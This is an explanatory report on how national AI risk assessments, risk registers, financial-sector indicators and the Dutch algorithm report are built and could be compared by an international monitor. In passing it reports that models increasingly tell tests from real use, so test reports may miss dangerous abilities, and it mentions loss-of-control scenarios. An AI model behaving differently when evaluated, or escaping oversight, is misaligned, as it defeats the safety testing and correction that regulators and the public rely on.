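# How national AI risk assessments are compared and monitored across governments

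## What counts as a national AI risk assessment, and who would compare them

A national risk assessment is a government's structured judgement of how likely and how damaging the main threats to the country are. The public usually sees it as a risk register, a list or chart that rates threats such as floods, pandemics and cyber attacks side by side. Governments now assess artificial intelligence too, but through several bodies. Emergency planners write registers, technical institutes test AI models, legislators sort uses of AI into classes, and advisers report on the country's position. People call all of this "AI risk assessment", although the results measure different things.

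A small number of countries and companies build the most capable models and sell them across borders, so a danger that one government finds will often concern others. But Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, describes governments' perceptions of AI risk as sharply divergent, above all between richer and poorer countries. Anyone comparing two national ratings therefore needs to know whether they differ because the dangers differ or because the methods do. Ratings are comparable when a reader can conclude from a difference between them that the dangers differ.

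### What "risk" means

The European Union's AI Act, its general AI law, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Risk registers use the same pair under the names likelihood and impact. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) treats this pair as insufficient for AI and borrows a finer division from research on natural disasters. Hazard is the source of possible harm, exposure is the people and things it could reach, and vulnerability is how badly they would fare if it did. If any one of these is absent, there is no risk, as with a volcano on an island where nobody lives.

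For example, a phone app might examine a photograph of a mole and tell the user whether it looks cancerous (the numbers here are invented). In country A, 200,000 people use the app and one in a thousand has a melanoma, so 200 users have one. The app wrongly reassures one in ten of them, or 20 people. Half of those see a doctor anyway, so 10 are diagnosed late. In country B, only 20,000 people use the app, and at the same rates it wrongly reassures 2 patients. Skin specialists are scarce there and neither patient sees one, so both are diagnosed late. Country A has five times as many late diagnoses, but each user in country B is twice as likely to be diagnosed late.

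The hazard, an error rate of one in ten, is the same in both countries, so a laboratory test would give the app the same score in either. The difference in risk comes entirely from exposure and vulnerability. Impact is a separate factor, because the harm from a late diagnosis depends on the treatment available. Zanotti and colleagues also point out that even a minimal hazard can create a high risk when exposure is large enough, as it is for any AI product with hundreds of millions of users.

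Some government offices divide risk differently. A briefing book for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists (2026) uses threat, vulnerability and consequence, a split common in national security work. Exposure is not a separate category, so a national security analyst might count the number of users under consequence, where a disaster planner would list it separately. According to the briefing book, the right thing to analyse is more often people and machines working together than the model alone. That fits the mole app, where much depended on whether the patient saw a doctor.

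The app is easier to assess than many newer AI risks because a health service can count late diagnoses, while for those risks there is little to count. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) distinguishes risk, where analysts work from likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where they cannot reliably estimate one or both. A register can hide that distinction by placing a flood rating based on decades of river records beside an AI rating based on the opinion of a few experts.

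### Four kinds of government output

| Output | Question behind it | Object of the judgement | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in a general risk register | How likely is this event here, and how bad would it be? | An event or scenario in one country | A place on scales of likelihood and impact |
| Test report on a model | What can this model do, and do its safeguards hold? | One version of one model | Scores and described findings |
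| Legal classification | What must the maker or user of this system do? | A category of AI use | A tier with duties attached |
| Periodic report on the national situation | How do the country's AI risks stand, and what has changed? | The country as a whole | A narrative, sometimes with indicators |

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the external version of the government's National Security Risk Assessment. It rates a broad range of risks by likelihood and potential impact. Defence Online (2026) reports seven new entries, including cyber attacks on water, data and police systems, and describes AI as speeding up the spread and sophistication of cyber attacks. Because AI makes other threats worse in that account, a reader who wants to know how Britain rates AI may have to piece the answer together from several entries.

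The same reader would also need a second document. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure rather than a sudden emergency. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* of 8 July 2025 treats such pressures separately and covers 26 of them under seven themes. It is the closest British equivalent to a periodic report on the national AI situation, but AI is only part of its subject and it was the first of its kind. A full periodic report would come out at regular intervals and describe what had changed since the last one. According to the analysis, chronic risks can raise the likelihood and impact of acute ones. Anyone who added a chronic AI entry to the register's cyber entries could therefore count part of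 the same danger twice.

Test reports come from AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, which works with the national security community and with companies, as the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026. Testers give a model tasks and record what it can do, or try to get past its safeguards. Much more evidence is needed before a finding about a model supports a conclusion about a country. For example, Régis and colleagues write that analysts may know that advanced systems can help with certain cyber tasks and still be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe cyber attacks across an economy will become.

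The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by independent experts, calls this problem an "evaluation gap" (quoted in Computer Weekly), meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A reassuring test report may therefore have missed a dangerous ability, quite apart from how many people the model will reach.

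Legal classification has another purpose, which is to set companies' obligations. Zanotti and colleagues describe how the EU's AI Act, as lawmakers approved it in 2024, sorts uses of AI into tiers. The act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for others, such as predictive justice systems. Chatbots have transparency requirements, and spam filters fall under voluntary codes of conduct. These tiers are a poor measure of danger. Zanotti and colleagues cite a criticism by the scholars Prainsack and Forgó that software legally classed as a medical device is high-risk whatever its actual use, while a smartwatch that may pose similar risks is not, because the law treats it as a lifestyle gadget.

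Treating these outputs as interchangeable can make countries seem to disagree when they do not. Suppose that one country's institute finds that a new model can carry out difficult cyber attacks, while a neighbour's register rates a serious attack on its power grid as very unlikely. Both can be right, because the institute assessed what the model can do wherever it runs, while the register covers the likelihood of an event in one country, given that country's defences. Similarly, a chatbot may fall in a light tier of the EU's AI Act while a safety institute tests whether the underlying model can help with weapons. The chatbot's tier does not mean that EU lawmakers consider the model harmless, and the act has a separate category of systemic risk for general-purpose models.

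Gaps are perhaps the easiest thing to misread. A country's lack of legal tiers for AI doesn't by itself show whether its residents face more or less risk. A missing register entry doesn't mean that officials assessed AI and found it safe, since they may have filed it under cyber crime or long-term trends.

### Monitoring, evaluating, verifying and regulating

Proposals for international oversight of AI often use the words "evaluate", "verify", "regulate" and "monitor" loosely. An app that assesses photographs of moles can illustrate the differences. A laboratory evaluates the app when it tests it on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses, judging one thing at one time. An inspector verifies a claim by confirming that the company ran the tests it reported, and ran them on the version it now sells. A health authority regulates the app when it sets a rule with consequences, such as forbidding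 its sale unless a doctor reviews each result. A ministry monitors when it counts late diagnoses in every region each year, using the same method, and publishes the changes.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) uses "verification" narrowly, for the engineering step of assessing whether a system works as specified. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) applies the word to safety commitments, which outsiders should be able to check, compare and track over time. An international monitor needs this broader sense because it would depend heavily on what states and companies report about themselves. "Evaluation" also has two meanings. A model evaluation is a test of software, whereas an external evaluation is a review of a country's own assessment by outsiders, such as experts from other states.

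Monitoring means collecting evidence on AI risk from many countries at regular intervals, comparing it and reporting changes. It draws on evaluations and needs some verification before anyone should trust the results. A monitoring body does not need the power to regulate, which should make it easier for states to accept, but without that power it would have little leverage over a government that sent no evidence.

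### Who might do the comparing

Five bodies or processes matter most for this section. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries that works on statistics and policy standards, adopted principles on AI in 2019. The G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies, began its Hiroshima process on generative AI in 2023 and agreed a code of conduct for developers late that year. The OECD then built a framework through which companies report how they apply the code. *Inside AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI site, is the first in a series on the submissions under version 2.0 of the framework. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and that of the AI safety institutes. The institutes multiplied after a British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and their international network dates from November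 2024. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which had editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members began three-year terms on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

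As of early December 2026, none of these has a mandate to collect national AI risk assessments and compare them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limit the UN panel to synthesising existing research in one annual report that does not prescribe policy. The resolution does not require states to submit anything. The panel must also exclude the military domain, which would complicate any use of national registers that cover attacks by hostile states.

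The *International AI Safety Report* does not collect governments' assessments either. It reviews the science, with technical feedback from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its writers have full discretion over the text and make no specific policy recommendations. The G7's Hiroshima framework gathers reports from companies, and the safety institutes' network works on testing and research.

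The OECD comes closest in practice. Besides the company reports, its AI site has a monitor of AI incidents and an index of countries' progress in implementing the OECD's recommendation on AI. That index measures policy, as does Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for the World Internet Conference. Their work examined the governance readiness of 24 countries, meaning how far each has the laws, bodies, tests and procedures to deal with AI risks. They ask readers not to treat the result as a ranking. A well-prepared country can still face high risk, particularly if it uses AI heavily.

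Several proposals would go further. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management within a year, with independent oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticises the UN Security Council for passing over the idea when it discussed AI. The United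 States and China have agreed on a smaller step, a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents, which Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* calls the most concrete outcome of their leaders' meeting in September 2026.

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University sets out some options for comparing countries in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. An outside body can assess each country itself, as the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification does for hunger. This makes countries easier to compare but is expensive. Alternatively, governments can assess themselves and report to a central body, as they do to the World Health Organization on epidemics, but the quality of the reports then varies by country. She suggests that the OECD's and UNESCO's AI observatories "could expand to take on this mandate", which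 implies that they do not have it now.

Kerry and colleagues argued in February 2025 that it was too early to consolidate AI governance in one institution, because many overlapping forums adapt faster and the others can carry on when one fails. Their argument is strongest against a central regulator. Several organisations could share the monitoring without any of them governing AI, but they would still have to agree on who writes the common questions and who compares the answers.

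## What an international monitor would track

Organisations that shared the monitoring would first need a common list of indicators, which are quantities or facts that bear on risk and can be observed repeatedly. Finance already has such a list from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009 to coordinate the work of national financial authorities. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides indicators into direct ones and proxies. The share of banks that use AI in lending is a direct indicator of adoption. The number of AI specialists that banks advertise for is a proxy, which is cheaper to collect but reveals little about what the banks do with AI.

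Indicators also differ in timing. A test in which a model breaks into a simulated hospital network can warn people before any hospital is harmed, whereas a count of hospitals that lost their records measures harm that has already happened. This distinction is less sharp for an international monitor than for a single government, because harm in one country can serve as a warning to others if they learn of it in time.

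### Five families of indicators

The table groups examples into five families. Some exist in a few countries, and others are only proposals. The update intervals are plausible, but most holders of the data now publish less often or not at all.

| Family | Indicator and unit | Who holds the data | Possible update | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model abilities | Longest cyber task a model completes unaided, in hours of expert work | Safety institutes, developers | Each major release | Before |
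| Model abilities | Dangerous biology tasks completed, in per cent of a fixed set | Safety institutes, developers | Each major release | Before |
| Use and computing power | Firms using AI, in per cent | Statistics offices | Every two weeks | Before |
| Use and computing power | Critical services that depend on one AI supplier, as a number | Sector regulators | Yearly | Before |
| Use and computing power | AI computing capacity in the country, in megawatts | Data centre operators, energy regulators | Quarterly | Before |
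| Incidents and harms | Serious AI incidents, per quarter | Regulators, police, incident databases | Monthly | After |
| Incidents and harms | Near misses, per quarter | Developers, firms that use AI | Monthly | Before |
| Incidents and harms | Losses to AI-assisted fraud, in money per 1,000 residents | Banks, police | Quarterly | After |
| Developers' precautions | Major releases that outsiders tested before launch, in per cent | Developers, safety institutes | Quarterly | Before |
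| Developers' precautions | Time from discovery of a safeguard failure to its repair, in days | Developers | Monthly | Either |
| States' preparations | Public bodies that meet core cyber security rules, in per cent | Cyber security agencies | Yearly | Before |
| States' preparations | Medical countermeasures in stock, in doses per 1,000 residents | Health ministries | Yearly | Before |

Model abilities are the one family of indicators that a monitor need not collect country by country. A model on sale in forty countries can do the same things in all of them, so one good set of tests could serve everyone. The monitor would need to choose carefully what to test, though. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that progress increasingly comes from combining models with tools and working environments. A score for a bare model may therefore understate what it can do with a web browser and a set of passwords.

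A country's computing power may not match its use of AI. It may host a huge data centre whose customers are all abroad, or have none and run its health service on foreign AI. Computing capacity mainly shows who could train or run powerful models and who could cut off others' access. A monitor needs figures on use to learn how exposed residents are. Counting the critical services that depend on one supplier, as the FSB recommends in finance, helps track a different danger, that one failure could affect many institutions at once.

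Near misses may be the most useful entry in the table, since they come from real use but occur before any harm. They are also among the hardest to obtain. Of the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Developers hold most of the data on their own precautions and could update it quickly, but a monitor would see it only if they chose to share it or a law required them to. Governments' preparations are easier to observe because laws and budgets are usually public, but these change slowly. A published plan is also weaker evidence than a measured result, such as the share of public bodies that meet security rules.

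### How the Financial Stability Board monitors AI in finance

In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) identified several ways AI could weaken the financial system. South Africa, as G20 president, then asked how authorities could monitor these risks. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025, interviewed some of them, and published its report on 10 October 2025. For four of the risks, the report gives possible indicators and describes what authorities were already doing.

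| Weak point | Examples of proposed indicators | What authorities reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | Critical AI services that depend on one supplier; cost and performance of rival services | Many ask about suppliers in surveys, but few ask how critical the service is |
| Markets moving together | Firms using each widely used model; statistical links between AI use and price swings | Few collect anything |
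| Cyber attacks | AI-related attacks by type; AI incidents at outside suppliers | Many count cyber incidents in general, with AI cases mixed in |
| Faulty models and weak controls | AI's share of the models a firm uses; supervisors' findings on AI controls | Many ask about controls in surveys |

The FSB also lists indicators for fraud and disinformation, where customer complaints could be the first sign. All of these indicators are suggestions, and each authority chooses what to collect. The FSB's decisions do not bind its members.

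The second row of the table shows how indirectly a proxy can measure a danger, in this case that many traders will rely on the same few models, get similar advice and sell at the same moment. A stress test, or a measurement of how the models interact, would address this directly, but the FSB reports that neither is available. It suggests counting the firms that use each popular model instead. It also cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, in the variance of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. Because an outage is a kind of accidental experiment, the result suggests that a good number of investors use the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool makes them trade alike.

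National authorities collect the data mostly by surveying the firms they supervise. They also use published sources and their regular supervisory reports, and some buy data from private providers. Most of the reporting is voluntary. Just over half of the supervisors who collect AI data publish aggregate results, and the rest publish nothing. The FSB based its own overview on 28 responses from one international organisation and authorities in 19 jurisdictions, while its membership covers 24 countries and jurisdictions.

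Britain has some of the richest published data. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, found that outside suppliers had implemented 33% of AI uses in British finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most-used suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18%. Switzerland's financial regulator found that over 90% of surveyed firms that use AI had chatbots from AI companies. The British 33% is a share of AI uses and the Swiss 90% is a share of firms, so comparing them doesn't show which country's financial sector depends more on outside suppliers.

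Comparisons could mislead even if two surveys asked identical questions. According to the FSB, some firms describe a bought model that they have modified as a third-party model, while others call it internally developed. A hypothetical bank with ten AI applications might have bought four and left them unchanged, bought and modified three, and built three itself. Its third-party share would be 40% if the modified models counted as internally developed and 70% if they counted as third-party. That gap is larger than the rise in Britain's third-party share between 2022 and 2024. Authorities also define AI differently, and a few have no definition.

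The FSB admits several other gaps. Some kinds of firm are more likely than others to answer voluntary surveys. Financial regulators often have no authority over AI suppliers, so they question the suppliers' customers instead. Authorities that ask which AI services are critical tend to rely on the firms' own judgement. Fewer than half of the respondents collect monitoring data every year, and none collect it more often, although developers release important new models much more frequently.

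Faster data are available, but they are less detailed. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau publishes a survey that asks businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services and whether they plan to within six months. The survey is cheap and quick, and it showed a sharp rise in AI use among lenders in 2025. However, it can't show whether a bank uses AI to draft emails or to approve mortgages, and its coverage of the largest institutions is uneven. The FSB advises reading several such proxies together. Some authorities also recommended cutting their own surveys to a few high-value questions, and one credited simple questions for a very high response rate.

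After its June 2026 plenary meeting, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) reported that powerful new AI models had worried regulators and might sharply increase cyber risks. On 10 June it opened a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI, which cover governance, the management of AI systems throughout their use, and cyber risk, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). At the end of August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers that the effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI. The FSB (2026) said then that it was considering what it could do within its mandate.

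The final version of the practices appeared on 15 October. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB dropped earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The FSB now warns that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, do not reason like humans and that their abilities can change when they gain new tools. EFE's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos* (2026) reports that safe adoption of AI will be prominent on the FSB's agenda for next year. Because the practices are for firms, it is unclear whether national authorities will ever ask them the same questions in the same year.

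Finance is probably easy to monitor because supervisors already know the firms, can compel answers, and have a standard format for reporting cyber incidents. An international monitor of AI in general would also have to cover schools, small businesses and private users, most of whom have no supervisor to question them.

### Why one model can pose different risks in two countries

The FSB's indicators mostly describe how institutions use AI and whom they depend on. A country's ability to withstand an AI-assisted attack is a separate matter, and tests of a model do not measure it. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose to measure it with indicators adapted from research on disasters and resilience. They sort them into three groups:

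- **Vulnerability** is the set of background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. For cyber attacks it includes how heavily a country relies on digital services. For chemical and biological attacks it includes population health and density.
- **Coping capacity** is what a country can draw on immediately after a shock, such as emergency services, incident response teams and stocks of medicine.
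- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff or requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders.

"Vulnerability" is broader here than in the division into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, because it includes reliance on digital services, which a disaster researcher would probably count as exposure. Anyone combining the two schemes would have to avoid counting that reliance twice. Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that vulnerability overlaps with coping capacity. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if a society did not respond at all, but rejected this definition because that harm would be hard to measure.

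An invented example shows how these differences compound. Suppose a new model helps criminals turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack within two days. Countries A and B each have 1,000 hospital systems with the flaw. Hospitals in A repair 90% of them in time, and criminals break into the other 100. Hospitals in B repair half, and criminals break into the other 500. Response teams take one day to restore a system in A and ten days in B. In total, A loses 100 days of hospital computing and B loses 5,000, fifty times as much from the same model.

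Slower repair made B's losses five times larger, slower recovery made them ten times larger, and the two effects multiplied. A monitor that averaged a "repair score" and a "recovery score" would miss this. It would also have to decide how much each score should count, which Gandhi and colleagues describe as hard when there are few past shocks to learn from. They present their choice of indicators as illustrative.

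Some of the proposed proxies are rough. For example, one suggestion is to estimate a country's supply of cyber security professionals from its number of GitHub users. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, so a country with many hobby programmers and few security specialists would look better prepared than it is.

A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, pointed to some concrete weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles, the screening of purchases that could be used in chemical or biological attacks, and government bodies' compliance with basic security requirements. It could not establish whether Australia was resilient enough, because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience and there were no comparable results from other countries. For the same reasons, it did not include an overall score. For biological risks, the trial could use an international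 health security index that publishes its component scores, but no cyber security index with usable detail was found. Much of the information was out of date.

An international monitor could help to solve the lack of comparison. Measuring twenty countries in the same way would at least show which had unusually slow repairs or low stocks, though not how fast repairs or how large stocks need to be. The framework so far covers only cyber attacks and chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over advanced AI but decided that the definitions were not yet good enough for assessing a whole society.

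A country profile of this kind could change how developers and governments respond to the same test result. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that an AI system with some offensive cyber ability might be a lower priority where cyber resilience is high, and that developers might set stricter safeguards for places where it is low. But criminals in a country with high resilience can attack hospitals in a country with low resilience, so looser safeguards in the first country leave the second exposed. Varying safeguards by country works better for harms that stay where the user is.

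### From an indicator to an alert

An indicator can serve as a warning only once someone has decided which readings call for action. The simplest rule is a threshold, a value fixed in advance. A trend rule is based on the direction or speed of change, even if the level is still modest. A combination rule requires several signals to agree.

The FSB lists its indicators without trigger values, and British figures show why the choice of trigger matters. The top three model suppliers had a combined share of 44% in 2024, so a 50% threshold would not have produced an alert. A rule based on the trend would have flagged the rise from 18%. However, the surveys are two years apart, so the trend rests on two readings, and part of the rise could come from a change in how firms filled in the form.

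Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend matching the response to the kind of harm. They prioritize prompt containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly. For effects that build up slowly, such as changes in employment or education, they advise sustained monitoring and early adjustment, which in practice means watching trends. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test models before release against capability thresholds set in advance. A trend in such harms would appear only after more than one catastrophe.

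Any rule for raising an alert can miss real surges or give false alarms. In an illustrative example, a monitor reviews 100 country reports on AI-assisted attacks against hospitals, and a serious surge is building in 10 of them. A low threshold catches 9 of the 10 surges but gives 18 false alarms. A high threshold gives only 2 false alarms but catches only 5 surges. A third rule requires the low threshold plus a second signal, such as a jump in insurance claims, which appears in 8 of 10 real surges and 1 of 10 quiet cases. If the two signals are independent within each group, this rule catches about 7 surges and gives about 2 false alarms.

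| Rule | Surges caught | Surges missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 9 | 1 | 18 | 9 of 27 |
| High threshold | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 of 7 |
| Low threshold and second signal | 7 | 3 | 2 | 7 of 9 |

The best rule depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose a false alarm costs €1 million in extra checks. If a missed surge costs €20 million, the low threshold is cheapest at €38 million (18 false alarms and one missed surge), against €62 million for the combination and €102 million for the high threshold. If a missed surge costs €5 million, the combination is cheapest at €17 million, against €23 million for the low threshold and €27 million for the high threshold. Here the combination beats the high threshold whatever a missed surge costs, because it gives the same number of false alarms and misses fewer surges.

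That advantage assumes that the two signals go wrong independently. If insurers and hospitals are both reacting to the same mistaken press report, both signals will appear, and the monitor will become more confident without having better evidence. A body that collects evidence from many countries would need to trace where each report came from before counting it as a separate signal.

The table also shows how evidence should change a forecast, a process called Bayesian updating. Before any signal, the chance that a given report hides a surge is 10%. It rises to one in three once the low threshold is crossed, and to nearly 80% after the second signal. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how networks of linked probabilities could do the same on a larger scale, revising a risk estimate as new benchmark scores, incidents, and results of attempts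 to break safeguards arrive. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and reports no consensus on the best current method. The networks need a probability for each link, and well-calibrated estimates from experts are hard to obtain.

The difficulty is worse when events are rare. If only 1 report in 100 hid a surge, the low threshold would give about 20 false alarms for each real warning. Nobody can calculate this ratio for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody knows how rare it is. Nuclear engineers deal with this by breaking an accident into smaller failures whose frequency they can observe, as the US Reactor Safety Study did in 1975. Jackson and colleagues argue that this method works poorly for general-purpose AI, because it assumes that analysts can specify in advance the main ways a system might fail. Thresholds for the worst outcomes therefore depend heavily on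 judgement about what is intolerable, a tradition that Jackson and colleagues trace to the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

False alarms can also do harm, because a hasty response can backfire and people who receive too many warnings stop acting on them. The FSB noted in June that repairing software flaws, though important, may add to problems if people do it hastily or badly. A monitor could ease the trade-off by attaching a cheap response to the low threshold and an expensive one to the high threshold. In the hospital example, a first alert might oblige the monitor only to call the national authority and ask what explains the number, which would cost closer to €1,000 than €1 million. At €1,000 each, 18 false alarms would cost €18,000, and the monitor could afford a threshold low enough to catch 9 of the 10 surges.

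## How governments rate AI in their national risk assessments

Governments that publish risk registers have to rate rare and uncertain dangers on a fixed scale. Britain publishes its scale as well as its ratings, so readers can see where the scoring includes AI and where it doesn't.

### Britain's scored register

The *National Risk Register 2026* contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. Officials score each one for likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the scoring bands.

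| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Likelihood scores cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats can change much faster. A 4 for an IT failure therefore refers to a longer period than a 4 for a cyber attack.

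For each risk, officials write and rate a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic of an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. Officials rate this scenario's likelihood at 5–25% and its impact as catastrophic. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, which include human welfare, essential services, the economy and the international order.

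The department responsible for a risk also scores it, according to the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition. Panels of experts from industry, local bodies, charities and universities review the assessments.

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported at the time. The 2026 guide still treats it as a chronic risk, and chronic risks are not rated on the two scales. AI affects the scores indirectly, because whenever officials update the register, the owner of each acute risk must show with evidence how chronic risks such as AI interact with that risk and make it worse.

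The guide's main example is cyber attack, where AI can lower the skill that attackers need. The general cyber attack entry has a likelihood of 5–25% over two years and a moderate impact. A new entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, has a likelihood of 5–25% over five years and a significant impact. The guide has no figure for how much AI contributes to either rating.

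The width of the bands makes AI's contribution even harder to see. Suppose experts put the chance of a cyber attack at 6%, and new AI tools then raise it to 24%. The score stays at 4, although the chance has quadrupled. But a rise from 4% to 6% would move the score from 3 to 4. A reader comparing scores between editions could therefore miss a large effect of AI and notice a small one.

This may matter little to emergency planners, because the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever the cause. A hospital without power needs generators whether or not the attackers used AI. But an international monitor trying to find out whether AI is making Britain less safe would need to separate AI from other causes.

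### Britain's unscored AI entry

The UK Government's 2025 *Chronic risks analysis* includes a four-page entry on AI under technology and cyber security. The government gives no likelihood or impact ratings for any of the 26 chronic risks because it considers probabilistic assessment less effective for systemic, enduring risks. Instead, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science reviewed the literature, tested their reading of it with officials and academics, ran workshops on possible futures, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

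The AI entry concentrates on frontier AI. It covers biased decisions, tampering with training data, privacy, disinformation, fraud, the production of child sexual abuse material, job losses and lower income tax receipts. It links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the near future, it expects AI-made disinformation to increase mistrust and openly available models to help less sophisticated attackers. Over the longer term, it describes the number of jobs AI will displace as uncertain and says an AI arms race may make global agreement on misuse harder to reach.

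The entry does not cover loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the people who are supposed to direct it. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis answered a parliamentary question about whether the next national register would include such scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that the science ministry keeps a separate AI risk register that includes them. He said that the government reviews which scenarios belong in the national register, but he did not promise to add this one. He also did not describe how the ministry scores the risks in its own register, so his answer shows only that officials consider the risk worth recording.

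In a 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, the cyber security agency judged that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, as Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’ created by AI* reports. That judgment is about a trend, while the register's 5–25% is the chance that one particular bad scenario will happen, so both can be correct and neither can replace the other.

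The chronic analysis also describes AI at a single point in time, and ministers plan a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which is slow for a subject that changes so quickly. One of the few figures in the current AI entry, that the computing power used in training doubles every three to four months, comes from a government review published in 2023.

### The Netherlands: rating control of the risks

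The Dutch come closer to a regular national report on AI. A department of the privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (Dutch Data Protection Authority), monitors how algorithms and AI affect public values and fundamental rights, and publishes its findings about twice a year. The *AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024) makes no distinction between a single simple algorithm and a neural network. A formula that a town hall uses to select benefit claims for checking would be in scope, but would be well outside a British entry on frontier AI.

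The sixth edition of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, published in February 2026, rates nine "control pillars" on a four-step colour scale: on course, needs attention, needs heightened attention, and insufficient progress. The fourth edition, published in February 2025 as *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland*, includes the same pillars, so readers can follow them over a year.

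| Control pillar | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on fast-changing technology | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Attention | Attention | On course |
| Public trust and knowledge | On course | On course | On course |
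| Rules and powers for supervision | On course | Attention | Insufficient progress |
| Usable common standards | Insufficient progress | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Heightened attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Sight of incidents and lessons from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
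| Governance, risk management and audit | Heightened attention | Heightened attention | Heightened attention |

The number of pillars in the worst category rose from two to four. Supervision fell furthest, from the best category to the worst within a year. The authority attributes this to delays in setting up supervisory powers and to uncertainty over changes in the law. The European Commission had proposed postponing parts of the AI Act by 12 to 18 months.

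These colours describe how well the country is controlling AI, not how likely a harm is or how many people it would affect. For one pillar, a better rating may even accompany greater risk. The authority moved the national AI ecosystem to "on course" because of new investment and a planned Dutch AI factory, but more investment probably means more use of AI and more exposure to its risks. Anyone who averaged the nine colours into one score would count that change as an improvement in safety.

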